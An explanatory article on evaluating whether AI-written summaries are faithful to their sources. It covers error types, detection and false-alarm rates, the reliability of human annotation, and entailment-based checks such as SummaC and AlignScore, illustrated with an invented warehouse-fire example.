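# How far automated checks of AI summary faithfulness can be trusted

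## What it means for a summary to be faithful

Automatic summarisation uses a program to turn one or more documents, called the source, into a shorter text that keeps their main content. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise news articles, meetings and search results for a great many people. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. Summaries written by LLMs often include some detail that the source does not support, and because the prose is fluent, a reader who has not seen the source is unlikely to notice.

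A developer or regulator may want to claim that no more than 2% of a set of summaries contain an error. People can read a sample, but only a program can read them all. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search pages, have more than 2 billion users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers 98,020 claims from these answers and reports that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The AI company Vectara has kept a public leaderboard of "hallucination rates" (rates of unsupported content) since 2023, and the original rates come from its own detection model. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), limitations in current detectors led the company to build a second version that uses a language model as a judge. How far such figures can be trusted depends first on what counts as an error, and then on how often the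 program is wrong.

### A worked example

Take an invented news article:

> A fire broke out at a warehouse in Leeds on Monday night. Two firefighters were treated for smoke inhalation. Police are investigating whether it was started deliberately. The owner, Harlow Foods, said no staff were inside.

And an invented summary of it:

> A fire hit a Harlow Foods warehouse in Leeds on Monday. Two firefighters were hurt. Police said the fire was started deliberately.

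Sentence 1 is faithful, although no single sentence of the article supports all of it. The article's first sentence gives the fire, the warehouse, the city and the day, and only its last sentence connects the building with Harlow Foods. Sentence 2 is borderline. Some readers would accept that a firefighter with smoke inhalation is hurt, while others would say the treatment may have been a precaution. People who label summaries for research disagree over cases like this.

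Sentence 3 is unfaithful. In the article, the police are still investigating whether someone started the fire deliberately, but in the summary they have reached a conclusion. All seven words of the sentence appear in the article, so a program that only counted shared words would miss the error.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that separates these cases. A statement s passes if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source, at some chosen level of confidence. "According to the article, police said the fire was started deliberately" fails. The statement must also make sense by itself, because a hearer can't judge "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he was and when. The test allows inference, so a faithful summary can paraphrase its source, combine facts from it and calculate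 from them. For example, from a paragraph with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, Rashkin and colleagues accept that he was 25 when the album came out, though the paragraph never gives his age.

Under the strict rule that *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) describes as standard in research, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The warehouse summary fails because of sentence 3, however good the rest may be. A summary can also be split into claims, which can be smaller than sentences. A claim is the smallest statement that a source can support or fail to support on its own. Sentence 1 contains several (that there was a fire, that it was in Leeds, that it was on Monday, that the warehouse belongs to Harlow Foods). Whoever splits a text into claims has to keep its hedges. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*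 (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) points out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, so a splitter that drops the "likely" creates an error that wasn't in the summary.

### True, complete and well cited

Faithfulness to a source is different from factuality, which means being true of the world. If the police announce next week that the fire was arson, sentence 3 will be right about the cause but still unfaithful to Monday's article. If the reporter got the day wrong, "on Monday" is faithful but false. Because of this difference, researchers from different fields can reach opposite verdicts on the same output. Liu, Gangal and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when a user asks for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination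 because it contradicts the text, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

A serious objection to taking the source as the only standard is that it penalises all added information, including what good writers add. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. On one dataset of science summaries, the human texts scored below the models' average when the checks used only the source, but their scores recovered when the checks could also use outside knowledge. They suggest that people more often add background on purpose, while models more often make it up.

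The narrower standard is still more practical for an audit. Checking whether a summary is faithful requires only the summary and its source, whereas checking whether it is true can take open-ended research. Rashkin and colleagues likewise leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. Under this standard, though, some of the "errors" in a faithfulness rate will be harmless or even useful, and anyone quoting the rate ought to know that.

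A summary can be faithful without being complete. "A fire broke out at a warehouse in Leeds" is faithful to the article, although it leaves out the firefighters and the police. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, had people score English summaries from three leading commercial models of 2024. The summaries averaged 87% for faithfulness and about 52% for completeness, which measures how many of the source's key facts a summary includes. Their guidelines do not treat an omission as a faithfulness error. But Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, a survey of more than 40 studies, count omissions against faithfulness, and the same summaries would look much less faithful under that definition.

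Even under the narrower definition, a summary is unfaithful if it omits a qualifier and so changes the claim that remains, as sentence 3 does by dropping "investigating whether". *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of AI search answers, grades each sentence that cites a source on a five-level scale, because a choice between supported and unsupported tends to miss distortions in which a claim from the source loses a critical condition or has its direction reversed.

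Correct attribution, finally, concerns the link between a statement and the particular document offered as evidence. Imagine that the warehouse summary kept the article's exact words about smoke inhalation and cited the Harlow Foods home page for them. The statement would be faithful to the article and the citation would be wrong. The reverse also occurs, since an answer can repeat a falsehood and correctly cite the document it came from, as *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) notes. (Confusingly, that paper reserves "faithfulness" for whether a citation reflects the process by which the model reached its answer.)

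A similar but smaller question is whether a summary must say who made a claim. A summary of the warehouse article that read "No staff were inside" would present the company's claim as fact. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, allow this when the source names the speaker, but require the summary to convey the uncertainty when the speaker is anonymous. Another team could reasonably be stricter, and would then report a higher error rate.

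### Errors that contradict and errors that add

The usual division of unfaithful content into intrinsic and extrinsic errors comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from four neural systems and asked three trained annotators to mark every unsupported span of words. Intrinsic errors misuse material from the article. One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", when the article described Khan as a likely rival in the coming election and Boris Johnson as mayor. Extrinsic errors add material that is not in the article, such as the first name "Nigel" for the politician Zac Goldsmith.

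Depending on the system, 17% to 20% of summaries had an intrinsic error and 63% to 72% had an extrinsic one. The reference summaries were the journalists' own opening sentences, and 73% of them had extrinsic content, because the journalists were introducing their stories and drew on what they knew. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions that were true and improved the summary, but they found that over 90% of the systems' extrinsic additions were wrong. Those systems and their error rates are long obsolete, but the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors is still used.

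The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors has also shifted. Originally, an intrinsic error only had to misrepresent the article, but later work often describes intrinsic errors as contradicting the source and extrinsic ones as statements that the source cannot verify. *HalluLens* (2025) uses "extrinsic hallucination" for something different, inconsistency with a model's training data. The plain words "contradicting" and "adding" are safer. "Three firefighters were treated for smoke inhalation" contradicts the warehouse article, and "The warehouse stored frozen food" adds to it. Sentence 3 is harder to place. It misrepresents the article's own material, so it is intrinsic in the original sense, but it contradicts the article only if the reader infers from the continuing investigation that the police have not yet announced a finding.

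Additions remain more common than contradictions. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences from a range of models and judged about 15% unfaithful, most of them fabrications (12% of all sentences) and few of them contradictions. They set aside a further 9% of all sentences, which followed from the source only with outside knowledge. For GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the unfaithful share was about 6%. The imbalance between additions and contradictions matters for checking because a program can catch a contradiction by finding the passage that conflicts with the summary, but to catch an addition it has to establish that nothing in the entire source supports it.

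### Measuring a check

Researchers have built three main kinds of automated check. A textual entailment check uses a classifier trained on pairs of texts to estimate whether a reader who accepts the source would also accept the summary. A question-answering check generates questions from the summary ("What did police say about the fire?"), answers them from the source and compares those answers with the ones in the summary. An LLM judge is a large language model given both texts and asked for a verdict.

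The way to test any of them is to run it on summaries that people have already labelled. Here is an invented result for 1,000 summaries:

| | People: unfaithful | People: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Check passes it | 30 | 855 | 885 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of unfaithful summaries that the check flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of faithful summaries that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 92.5%, but a program that passed everything would score 90% because most of the summaries are faithful. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of unfaithful summaries flagged (70%) and the share of faithful summaries passed (95%), which gives 82.5%. A program that passes everything gets a balanced accuracy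 of 50%, the same as chance.

These numbers are close to those of a real check. When Ding and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge individual sentences, excluding disputed ones, it detected 71.0% of unfaithful sentences and had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, which together imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of faithful ones. Balanced accuracy alone is not enough to work out the false alarm rate. A check that caught 95% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 30% of faithful ones would also score 82.5%, and it would flag 365 of the 1,000 summaries in the table.

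Many papers instead report a metric's correlation with human judgement, which *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes as a common way to validate a new metric. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. Correlation suits checks that return a score rather than a verdict. Maynez and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.43 between entailment scores and human faithfulness labels, against less than 0.2 for ROUGE, an older measure that counts overlapping words.

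A correlation doesn't show how many errors of each type a check makes, and it depends on the mix of summaries in the test. For the table above, Pearson's coefficient is 0.61. If the same check, with the same detection and false alarm rates, is run on 1,000 summaries of which only 20 are unfaithful, the correlation drops to 0.37. The check catches 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, so its raw rate, the share of summaries that it flags, is 6.3%. The true rate is 2%, exactly what the developer hoped to claim.

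## Human labels as the standard of comparison

The detection rate and the false alarm rate are both calculated as if the human labels were correct. If the annotators who labelled the summaries miss an error that the check finds, the finding counts as a false alarm. Annotators do miss errors, and they disagree about some sentences for good reasons, so a check's score means little unless the reader knows who the annotators were and what rules they followed.

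### How people label summaries

Annotators can give one verdict on a whole summary, judge each sentence or claim separately, or mark the exact words that lack support, as Maynez and colleagues asked theirs to do. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of 1,600 whole summaries, written by 16 systems from the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers (people paid by the task through an online marketplace) rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency, which corresponds to faithfulness.

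The experts and the crowd workers gave very different ratings. One summary of a story about a Queen's Guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace contains the sentence "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it an average of 2.0 for consistency and the crowd workers 3.4. Another summary of the same story got 5.0 from the experts and 3.2 from the crowd. Across the five examples that Fabbri and colleagues print, the experts' averages range from 1.7 to 5.0, while the crowd's range from 3.2 to 3.8. *HaRiM+* (2022) plots the ratings for the whole collection, averaged over the four qualities, and the crowd's look unrelated to the experts'.

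Yet the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did in their first round. Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. Annotators can evidently agree with each other and still be wrong. The experts' agreement improved after they received new instructions, and later researchers have mostly used the expert ratings.

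Careful screening can make crowd labels better than this. For *UniSumEval* (2024), researchers accepted only workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and a perfect score on a ten-question comprehension test. Labelling 2,025 summaries for three qualities cost more than $30,000, or about $15 a summary. But *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a count in which only 7 of 71 papers with human evaluations of summaries described any quality control.

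Smaller units make the task easier. Wang, Cho and Lewis (*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, 2020) showed crowd workers one summary sentence at a time beside the full article and asked whether the two were consistent, yes or no. Three workers judged each summary. Researchers call the labels QAGS, after the automated check that Wang and colleagues built. Agreement (alpha) was 0.51 for 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.34 for 239 from XSum, the collection of one-sentence BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues also used. The instructions told workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, so some "unfaithful" labels record bad grammar.

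### From ratings to yes or no

To compare checks across such different collections, researchers convert everything to one format. In *TRUE* (2022), a team from Google, Meta and Tel Aviv University did this for 11 collections, including SummEval and QAGS. A SummEval summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. For QAGS, a sentence counts as faithful if at least two of the three workers said yes, and a summary counts as faithful if all its sentences do. (Wang and colleagues had themselves averaged the sentence verdicts into a score.)

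Suppose the warehouse summary from the first section didn't have its false third sentence, and one of three annotators objected to "Two firefighters were hurt". The summary would count as unfaithful under the SummEval rule because of that annotator's 4, but as faithful under the QAGS rule because the other two annotators would outvote the objector.

The rules also lead to different labeling mistakes. Suppose that each of three annotators, independently, objects to a faithful one-sentence summary 10% of the time and misses an error in an unfaithful one 30% of the time. If every annotator must approve, 27% of the faithful summaries get the wrong label, but only about 3% of the unfaithful ones do. With a majority vote, the figures are about 3% and 22%. A perfect check would seem to miss errors under the first rule and raise false alarms under the second. After conversion, 81.6% of the SummEval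 summaries and 48.1% of the QAGS summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles count as faithful, but different systems wrote the two groups of summaries, so the gap does not measure the effect of the rules.

*TRUE* also looked for wrong labels. It found 10 in a random sample of 100 items from its collections, which include dialogue and fact-checking as well as summaries. Among 80 items that the three best checks had all apparently misjudged, it found 35 where the checks were right and the label was wrong.

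### Averaging over sentences

Zhang and colleagues suspected a more systematic fault, which they call averaging bias. People who give a summary a single verdict may pass it when most of it is right, regardless of the strict rule. To test for this bias, the researchers needed a verdict on every sentence, so they had five openly available models (three sizes of Qwen3, plus Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3) mark each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0).

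They combined these verdicts in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, so a summary with verdicts of 1, 1 and 0 scores 0. The mean gives partial credit, so the same summary scores 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum, provided the models are accurate.

Even in ideal conditions the two correlations can be close. With a perfect judge and strict annotators, the minimum matches the labels exactly and its correlation is 1. For the mean, Zhang and colleagues derive

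ρ² = M·p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1)),

where ρ is the correlation, M is the number of sentences in a summary and p is the chance that a sentence is faithful. For three sentences and p = 0.9, the correlation is 0.95.

An inaccurate judge can make the mean sentence score match strict annotators' labels better than the minimum does, because a single false flag drops the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. Suppose summaries have four sentences, 80% of sentences are faithful, and the judge catches every error but also flags a fifth of the faithful sentences. The mean then correlates slightly better than the minimum (0.56 against 0.54) with the labels of perfectly strict annotators. Zhang and colleagues therefore worked out how much judge error their test could tolerate on each of four benchmarks. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and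 the other two benchmarks had no limit. They labelled 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand and estimated error rates of 10% to 29%, which were below the limit wherever there was one.

They also counted the summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. They reviewed up to 25 of these from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Main contents | Models for which the mean fits the labels better | "Faithful" summaries that all five models flagged | Flagged sentences that the reviewer found unfaithful |
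|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | Answers to questions | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | Summaries of reports, papers, meetings and news | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | News summaries | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The two benchmarks with the clearest results, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, are the least informative about how people judge summaries. HaluEval has no human labels. It assumes that 10,000 existing reference summaries are faithful and pairs each with an unfaithful counterpart written by ChatGPT. The 14% shows that the references contain unsupported material, some of it leftover web text, but it does not measure how annotators judge summaries. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions and other texts that are not summaries. The reviewer set aside 54% of its sentences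 in the hand-labelled sample as unclear or fragments, which left 28 for estimating the models' accuracy.

On the other two benchmarks, the models split three to two. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues show that a small gap between the correlations does not rule out averaging by annotators, since the gap on AggreFact-CNN would be only 0.03 even if 60% of labels followed the averaging rule. But the test is also less reliable on that benchmark than they suggest. They write that the confidence intervals for the models' error rates lie below the limits, yet the AggreFact-CNN intervals in their appendix all extend past 17.5%, to between 22% and 26%. For 300 of the benchmark's 1,017 summaries, annotators had marked individual words and phrases, and researchers applied the strict rule afterwards. Nobody was asked for an overall impression of those summaries, so a missed error in them is an oversight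 rather than a result of averaging.

The hand review is better evidence that some labels are wrong, whatever the cause. One summary labeled "faithful" said Barcelona were six points clear, but the article said the team's manager was six games away from the title. The samples are small, though, and 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The reviewers were also the researchers. The models' verdicts were hidden, but a reviewer could tell which sentences the models had flagged because only those needed a label. Taken at face value, the figures for AggreFact-CNN imply that at least about 1.5% of its "faithful" labels are wrong. The true share is probably higher, because the count includes only errors that all five models caught.

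Human labels can miss errors even when people label each sentence separately. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on the individual claims within more than 10,000 sentences labelled this way, taken from TofuEval (summaries of dialogues) and MSumBench (the collection by Min and colleagues). All five models flagged some claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had labelled faithful, and in 9.8% of the MSumBench ones. A reviewer checked ten of these flagged sentences from each dataset and confirmed four errors in TofuEval and five in MSumBench. One sentence reported "unanimous support" for a resolution when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

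### Second opinions prompted by models

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined SummEval and the 235 QAGS summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, using the yes-or-no labels from *TRUE*. The researchers asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check every summary, explain their reasoning and quote any unsupported words. Two of the researchers then adjudicated cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

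When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of the QAGS cases (15 of 21) and 87% of the SummEval cases (55 of 63). Atasoy and colleagues conclude that models can catch subtle errors that annotators overlook. But the adjudicators saw the original label along with each model's reasons and quotations, and a specific objection with a quotation is persuasive.

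Their results are consistent with both explanations. Across the two collections, the adjudicators accepted 43 of the 44 errors that both models reported in summaries labelled faithful. When both models passed a summary labelled unfaithful, the adjudicators agreed with them in only 27 of 40 cases. The adjudicators did not simply defer to models, since they sided with GPT-5 Mini in only 4 of the 22 cases where it stood alone. In 19 of those 22, however, GPT-5 Mini had passed a summary that the label and Gemini both called unfaithful. The adjudicators mostly favoured whichever side reported an error. Their tie-breaking rule also helped the models. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the case went to a majority vote of the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators, so two models that agreed needed the support of only one adjudicator.

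To separate persuasion from real correction, some adjudicators would have to judge the same summaries without seeing the models' output. Min and colleagues, who warn that annotators may blindly endorse a model's decision, instead showed annotators arguments for both sides. One model argued that a sentence was faithful, another argued that it was not, and a third reviewed the arguments and gave a tentative verdict, which the annotators also saw. Measured against two expert examiners, the annotators' labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 80.1% for the labels of *UniSumEval*. The two collections contain different texts, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Seeing a tentative verdict can also sway annotators.

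Atasoy and colleagues estimate that relabelling also raised the share of unfaithful summaries, from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS. The 2.1-point change in SummEval is larger than the 2% error rate that a developer might want to claim.

### Careless labels and real ambiguity

The Barcelona label is a careless mistake. Anyone who sees the relevant passage of the article will correct it, and extra effort makes such mistakes rarer. If each annotator independently misses an error 20% of the time, a majority vote of three annotators misses it about 10% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 6%.

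Suppose 60% of careful readers accept "Two firefighters were hurt" as a summary of "Two firefighters were treated for smoke inhalation" and 40% do not. The two groups are applying different standards, so hiring more annotators would measure the split more precisely but could not show which group is right.

Ding and colleagues built their collection, VeriGray, to label such cases separately. They label a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the source establishes it only when combined with outside knowledge. In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but the article doesn't mention it. Annotators who chose this label had to cite a reliable web page for the missing knowledge. Knowledge of the language does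 not count as outside knowledge, since nobody could read the source without it.

A separate label, "Ambiguous", covers sentences with two readings that would get different verdicts. One summary includes the claim that a chemical plant had moved because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. Fewer than 1% of VeriGray's sentences are ambiguous in this way.

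"Two firefighters were hurt" fits best under Out-Dependent, because a reader needs to know that breathing smoke injures the airways to get from "treated for smoke inhalation" to "hurt". But "hurt" could also be read as covering anyone harmed by smoke, in which case the article supports the sentence by itself. And if the treatment may have been only a precaution, even medical knowledge doesn't establish that the firefighters were hurt, and the sentence is fabricated under the definitions of Ding and colleagues. The category makes annotators state what knowledge they are relying on, but they still have to decide what is part of a word's meaning and what is knowledge about the world.

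An audit's result depends heavily on which sentences it counts as unfaithful. Counting VeriGray's Out-Dependent sentences as unfaithful raises the overall rate from about 15% to about 24%. If the Ambiguous ones count too, GPT-5's rate rises from about 6% to about 22%. *TRUE* excludes outside knowledge in its definition, so it would count Out-Dependent sentences as unfaithful. An auditor has to decide how to count these categories before anyone starts labelling.

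A category for uncertain cases can also hide careless labels. FaithBench, the earlier collection from which Ding and colleagues took their articles, includes a claim that a golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one. Most annotators treated the claim as acceptable or debatable, but it was plainly wrong, because the record was five holes-in-one in a single day by all the players combined.

### When nearly everything is faithful

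Researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha as evidence that their labels are reliable. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement that actually occurred and D_e is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items at random. When almost every item gets the same rating, shuffling changes very little. D_e is then tiny, and a handful of disagreements is enough to bring alpha down to zero.

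Suppose two annotators judge 100 summaries and disagree on four. Alpha is 0.92 if each calls half of the summaries unfaithful, but −0.02 if each calls only two unfaithful, with no summary in common.

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had three annotators rate 100 answers from an AI system that draws on the Danish national encyclopedia. Faithfulness ratings averaged 4.78 out of 5, and alpha was 0.01. On the two other scales, where ratings averaged about 4.2, alpha was 0.50 and 0.60. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low figure to the lack of variation and add that even perfectly consistent annotators would score about 0. The second claim is wrong, because if annotators agree on every item and the items do not all get the same rating, observed disagreement (D_o) is 0 and alpha is 1.

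So an alpha of 0.01 reflects real disagreement. When one annotator marked an answer down, the others mostly did not. The ratings were not pure noise, though, because their averages had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with an LLM judge's scores. One annotator who is stricter than the rest can produce this pattern, since alpha counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement.

Summaries from the best current models are likely to raise the same difficulty. When only 2% are unfaithful, two annotators can agree on nearly every summary and still disagree about which ones contain errors. It is more useful to measure the share of one annotator's flags that a second annotator independently raises too. In the example where each annotator flags two summaries and they disagree on four, that share is zero, although they agree on 96% of the summaries.

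## Checks based on textual entailment

A textual entailment check uses a classifier, called an entailment model, to compare one text, the premise, with another, the hypothesis. Researchers call this task natural language inference. The model usually returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment, contradiction and "neutral", which means that the premise neither supports the hypothesis nor conflicts with it. For the premise "Two firefighters were treated for smoke inhalation" and the hypothesis "Two firefighters were hurt", the model might return 0.85 for entailment, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.13 for neutral. A faithfulness check uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and takes the probability of entailment as its score. The model should classify an error that conflicts with the source as contradiction and an added detail as neutral, but most checks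 count both as unsupported.

### Why whole articles were difficult

Entailment models learn from large collections of labelled pairs of short texts. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) reports average premise lengths of 16 to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) for widely used training sets. The documents in AggreFact, a benchmark of news summaries, average 439 tokens. The same paper introduces DiverSumm, a benchmark built from longer and more varied texts, whose documents average 2,566 tokens.

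Early attempts to use a whole article as the premise did badly. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) cite a test in which an off-the-shelf model was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In their own example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. When they compared that sentence with each document sentence separately, the highest score was 0.04.

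Faithful sentences can also score low when the premise is long. When Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini used entire documents as premises, most faithful summary sentences scored close to zero. Their whole-document method splits a long text into pieces that fit the model and averages the results, so the one piece that supports a sentence counts no more than the irrelevant ones.

One early remedy was to train a classifier on examples made from articles. For FactCC, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, generated these automatically by altering sentences from the source. They made faithful examples by translating a sentence into another language and back, and unfaithful ones by negating it or swapping a name, number or pronoun. But every example starts as a sentence from the article, whereas real summaries reword and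 combine sentences. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), FactCC fails on summaries that depart far from the source's wording. When Laban and colleagues tested it on six collections of labelled news summaries, its balanced accuracy averaged 62.8%, with 75.9% on the collection made for FactCC itself and 57.6% on the one by Maynez and colleagues.

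### SummaC step by step

SummaC keeps the off-the-shelf entailment model and changes what goes into it. The check splits the source and the summary into sentences and scores every possible pair. For each summary sentence it keeps only the highest score, which belongs to the source sentence that supports it best. It then averages these best scores:

score = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxᵢ e(i, j),

where N is the number of summary sentences and e(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j.

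Here are invented scores for the warehouse article and its summary:

| Source sentence | "A fire hit a Harlow Foods warehouse in Leeds on Monday" | "Two firefighters were hurt" | "Police said the fire was started deliberately" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at a warehouse in Leeds on Monday night | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Two firefighters treated for smoke inhalation | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Police investigating whether it was started deliberately | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
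| Owner, Harlow Foods, said no staff were inside | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Best score | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The sentence scores average 0.64. Sentence 1 is faithful but scores lowest, because no single source sentence mentions both the fire and Harlow Foods. Sentence 3 is false but scores well, because it shares "police" and "was started deliberately" with the source sentence about the investigation. This error raises the summary's score, which would be 0.60 without sentence 3.

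Averaging also gives partial credit, which would be a problem even if every score were right. A ten-sentence summary with nine sentences scored at 0.98 and one at 0.04 averages 0.89. An auditor who follows the strict rule should use the lowest sentence score instead.

Laban and colleagues built a second version that uses all the scores for a summary sentence, not just the highest. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 equal bands between 0 and 1, and a small trained layer turns the counts into one number. In November 2021, this version had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% across the six collections, compared with 72.1% for the simple version and 69.4% for the best earlier method. The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each collection using other labelled summaries from it, which a newly deployed check would not have.

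Splitting the texts was less essential than these results suggest. It raised the simple version's balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% when the entailment model was trained on one general collection, MNLI. But a model also trained on VitaminC, a collection that pairs each claim with one sentence that supports it and another that does not, scored 72.1% on both whole and split articles. The early failures were therefore due partly to the training data and partly to the length of the articles.

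### Longer passages and harder training examples

AlignScore, from 2023, gives the model more of the source at once. It cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against every chunk, and averages the sentences' best scores. The whole warehouse article fits into one chunk, so the model can connect the fire in the first sentence with the owner in the last. AlignScore's 4.7 million training examples come from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification.

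In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) re-ran AlignScore and SummaC on existing benchmarks. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a check scores a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one. Guessing would give 50%. AUC needs no cut-off, so it is not comparable with balanced accuracy. On five of the six collections in the SummaC benchmark, AlignScore had an AUC of 82.9% and SummaC 80.5%. On the 11 collections in *TRUE*, the figures were 86.2% and 82.5%. They fell to 82.0% and 78.7% when the researchers left out three collections to show performance on unfamiliar data. The researchers' own successor to AlignScore, LIM-RA, uses about a tenth as much training data, which they cleaned and supplemented with examples of altered names and numbers. It reached 87.6% on the SummaC benchmark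 and 87.0% on *TRUE*.

A fixed chunk is still too short for some sources. In DiverSumm's government reports, when a summary sentence combines several source sentences, those source sentences span 15 or more sentences 64% of the time. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini's INFUSE check therefore builds a separate premise for each summary sentence. It ranks the source sentences by how well each supports the summary sentence, then adds them to the premise one at a time, starting with the best, and runs the entailment model after each addition. It stops when the probability of "neutral" no longer falls, and keeps the entailment score from the step before.

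For sentence 1 of the warehouse summary, INFUSE might start with the source sentence about the fire in Leeds, which gives an entailment score of 0.35 and a neutral score of 0.60. Adding the sentence about Harlow Foods might change these to 0.90 and 0.08. If a third sentence raised the neutral score to 0.11, INFUSE would stop and return 0.90. This would correct SummaC's mistake on sentence 1 but would not help with sentence 3, where the misleading source sentence ranks first.

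The ranking also uses entailment in reverse, from summary to source. One source sentence read "He resigned from his post in order to make this appearance", and the summary said a police chief had resigned to appear on the BBC programme Question Time. The source sentence alone does not identify the man or the programme, so it scored 0.003 as a premise. With the summary as the premise, the score was 0.938, which moves the source sentence up the ranking.

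Averaged over seven summarisation tasks, INFUSE had an AUC of 65.8% in 2024, against 63.8% for the simple version of SummaC and 58.7% for checks against whole documents. INFUSE reached 80.5% on government reports and 76.2% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but was close to chance on chemistry papers (54.1%), news drawn from several articles (53.2%) and meetings (52.2%). A variant that also splits summary sentences into simpler ones did better on chemistry papers (59.3%) and worse on CNN and Daily Mail summaries (73.3%).

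*MiniCheck* (2024) changes the training examples instead. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences, and writes it again with one left out to produce an unfaithful example. For the fact that a fire hit a Harlow Foods warehouse, the two sentences might be "A fire broke out at a warehouse on Mill Road" and "Harlow Foods owns the warehouse on Mill Road." Without the second, the document no longer supports the claim, although most of the words still match. A second method starts from real documents, deletes sentences one by one and has GPT-4 judge which facts are still supported.

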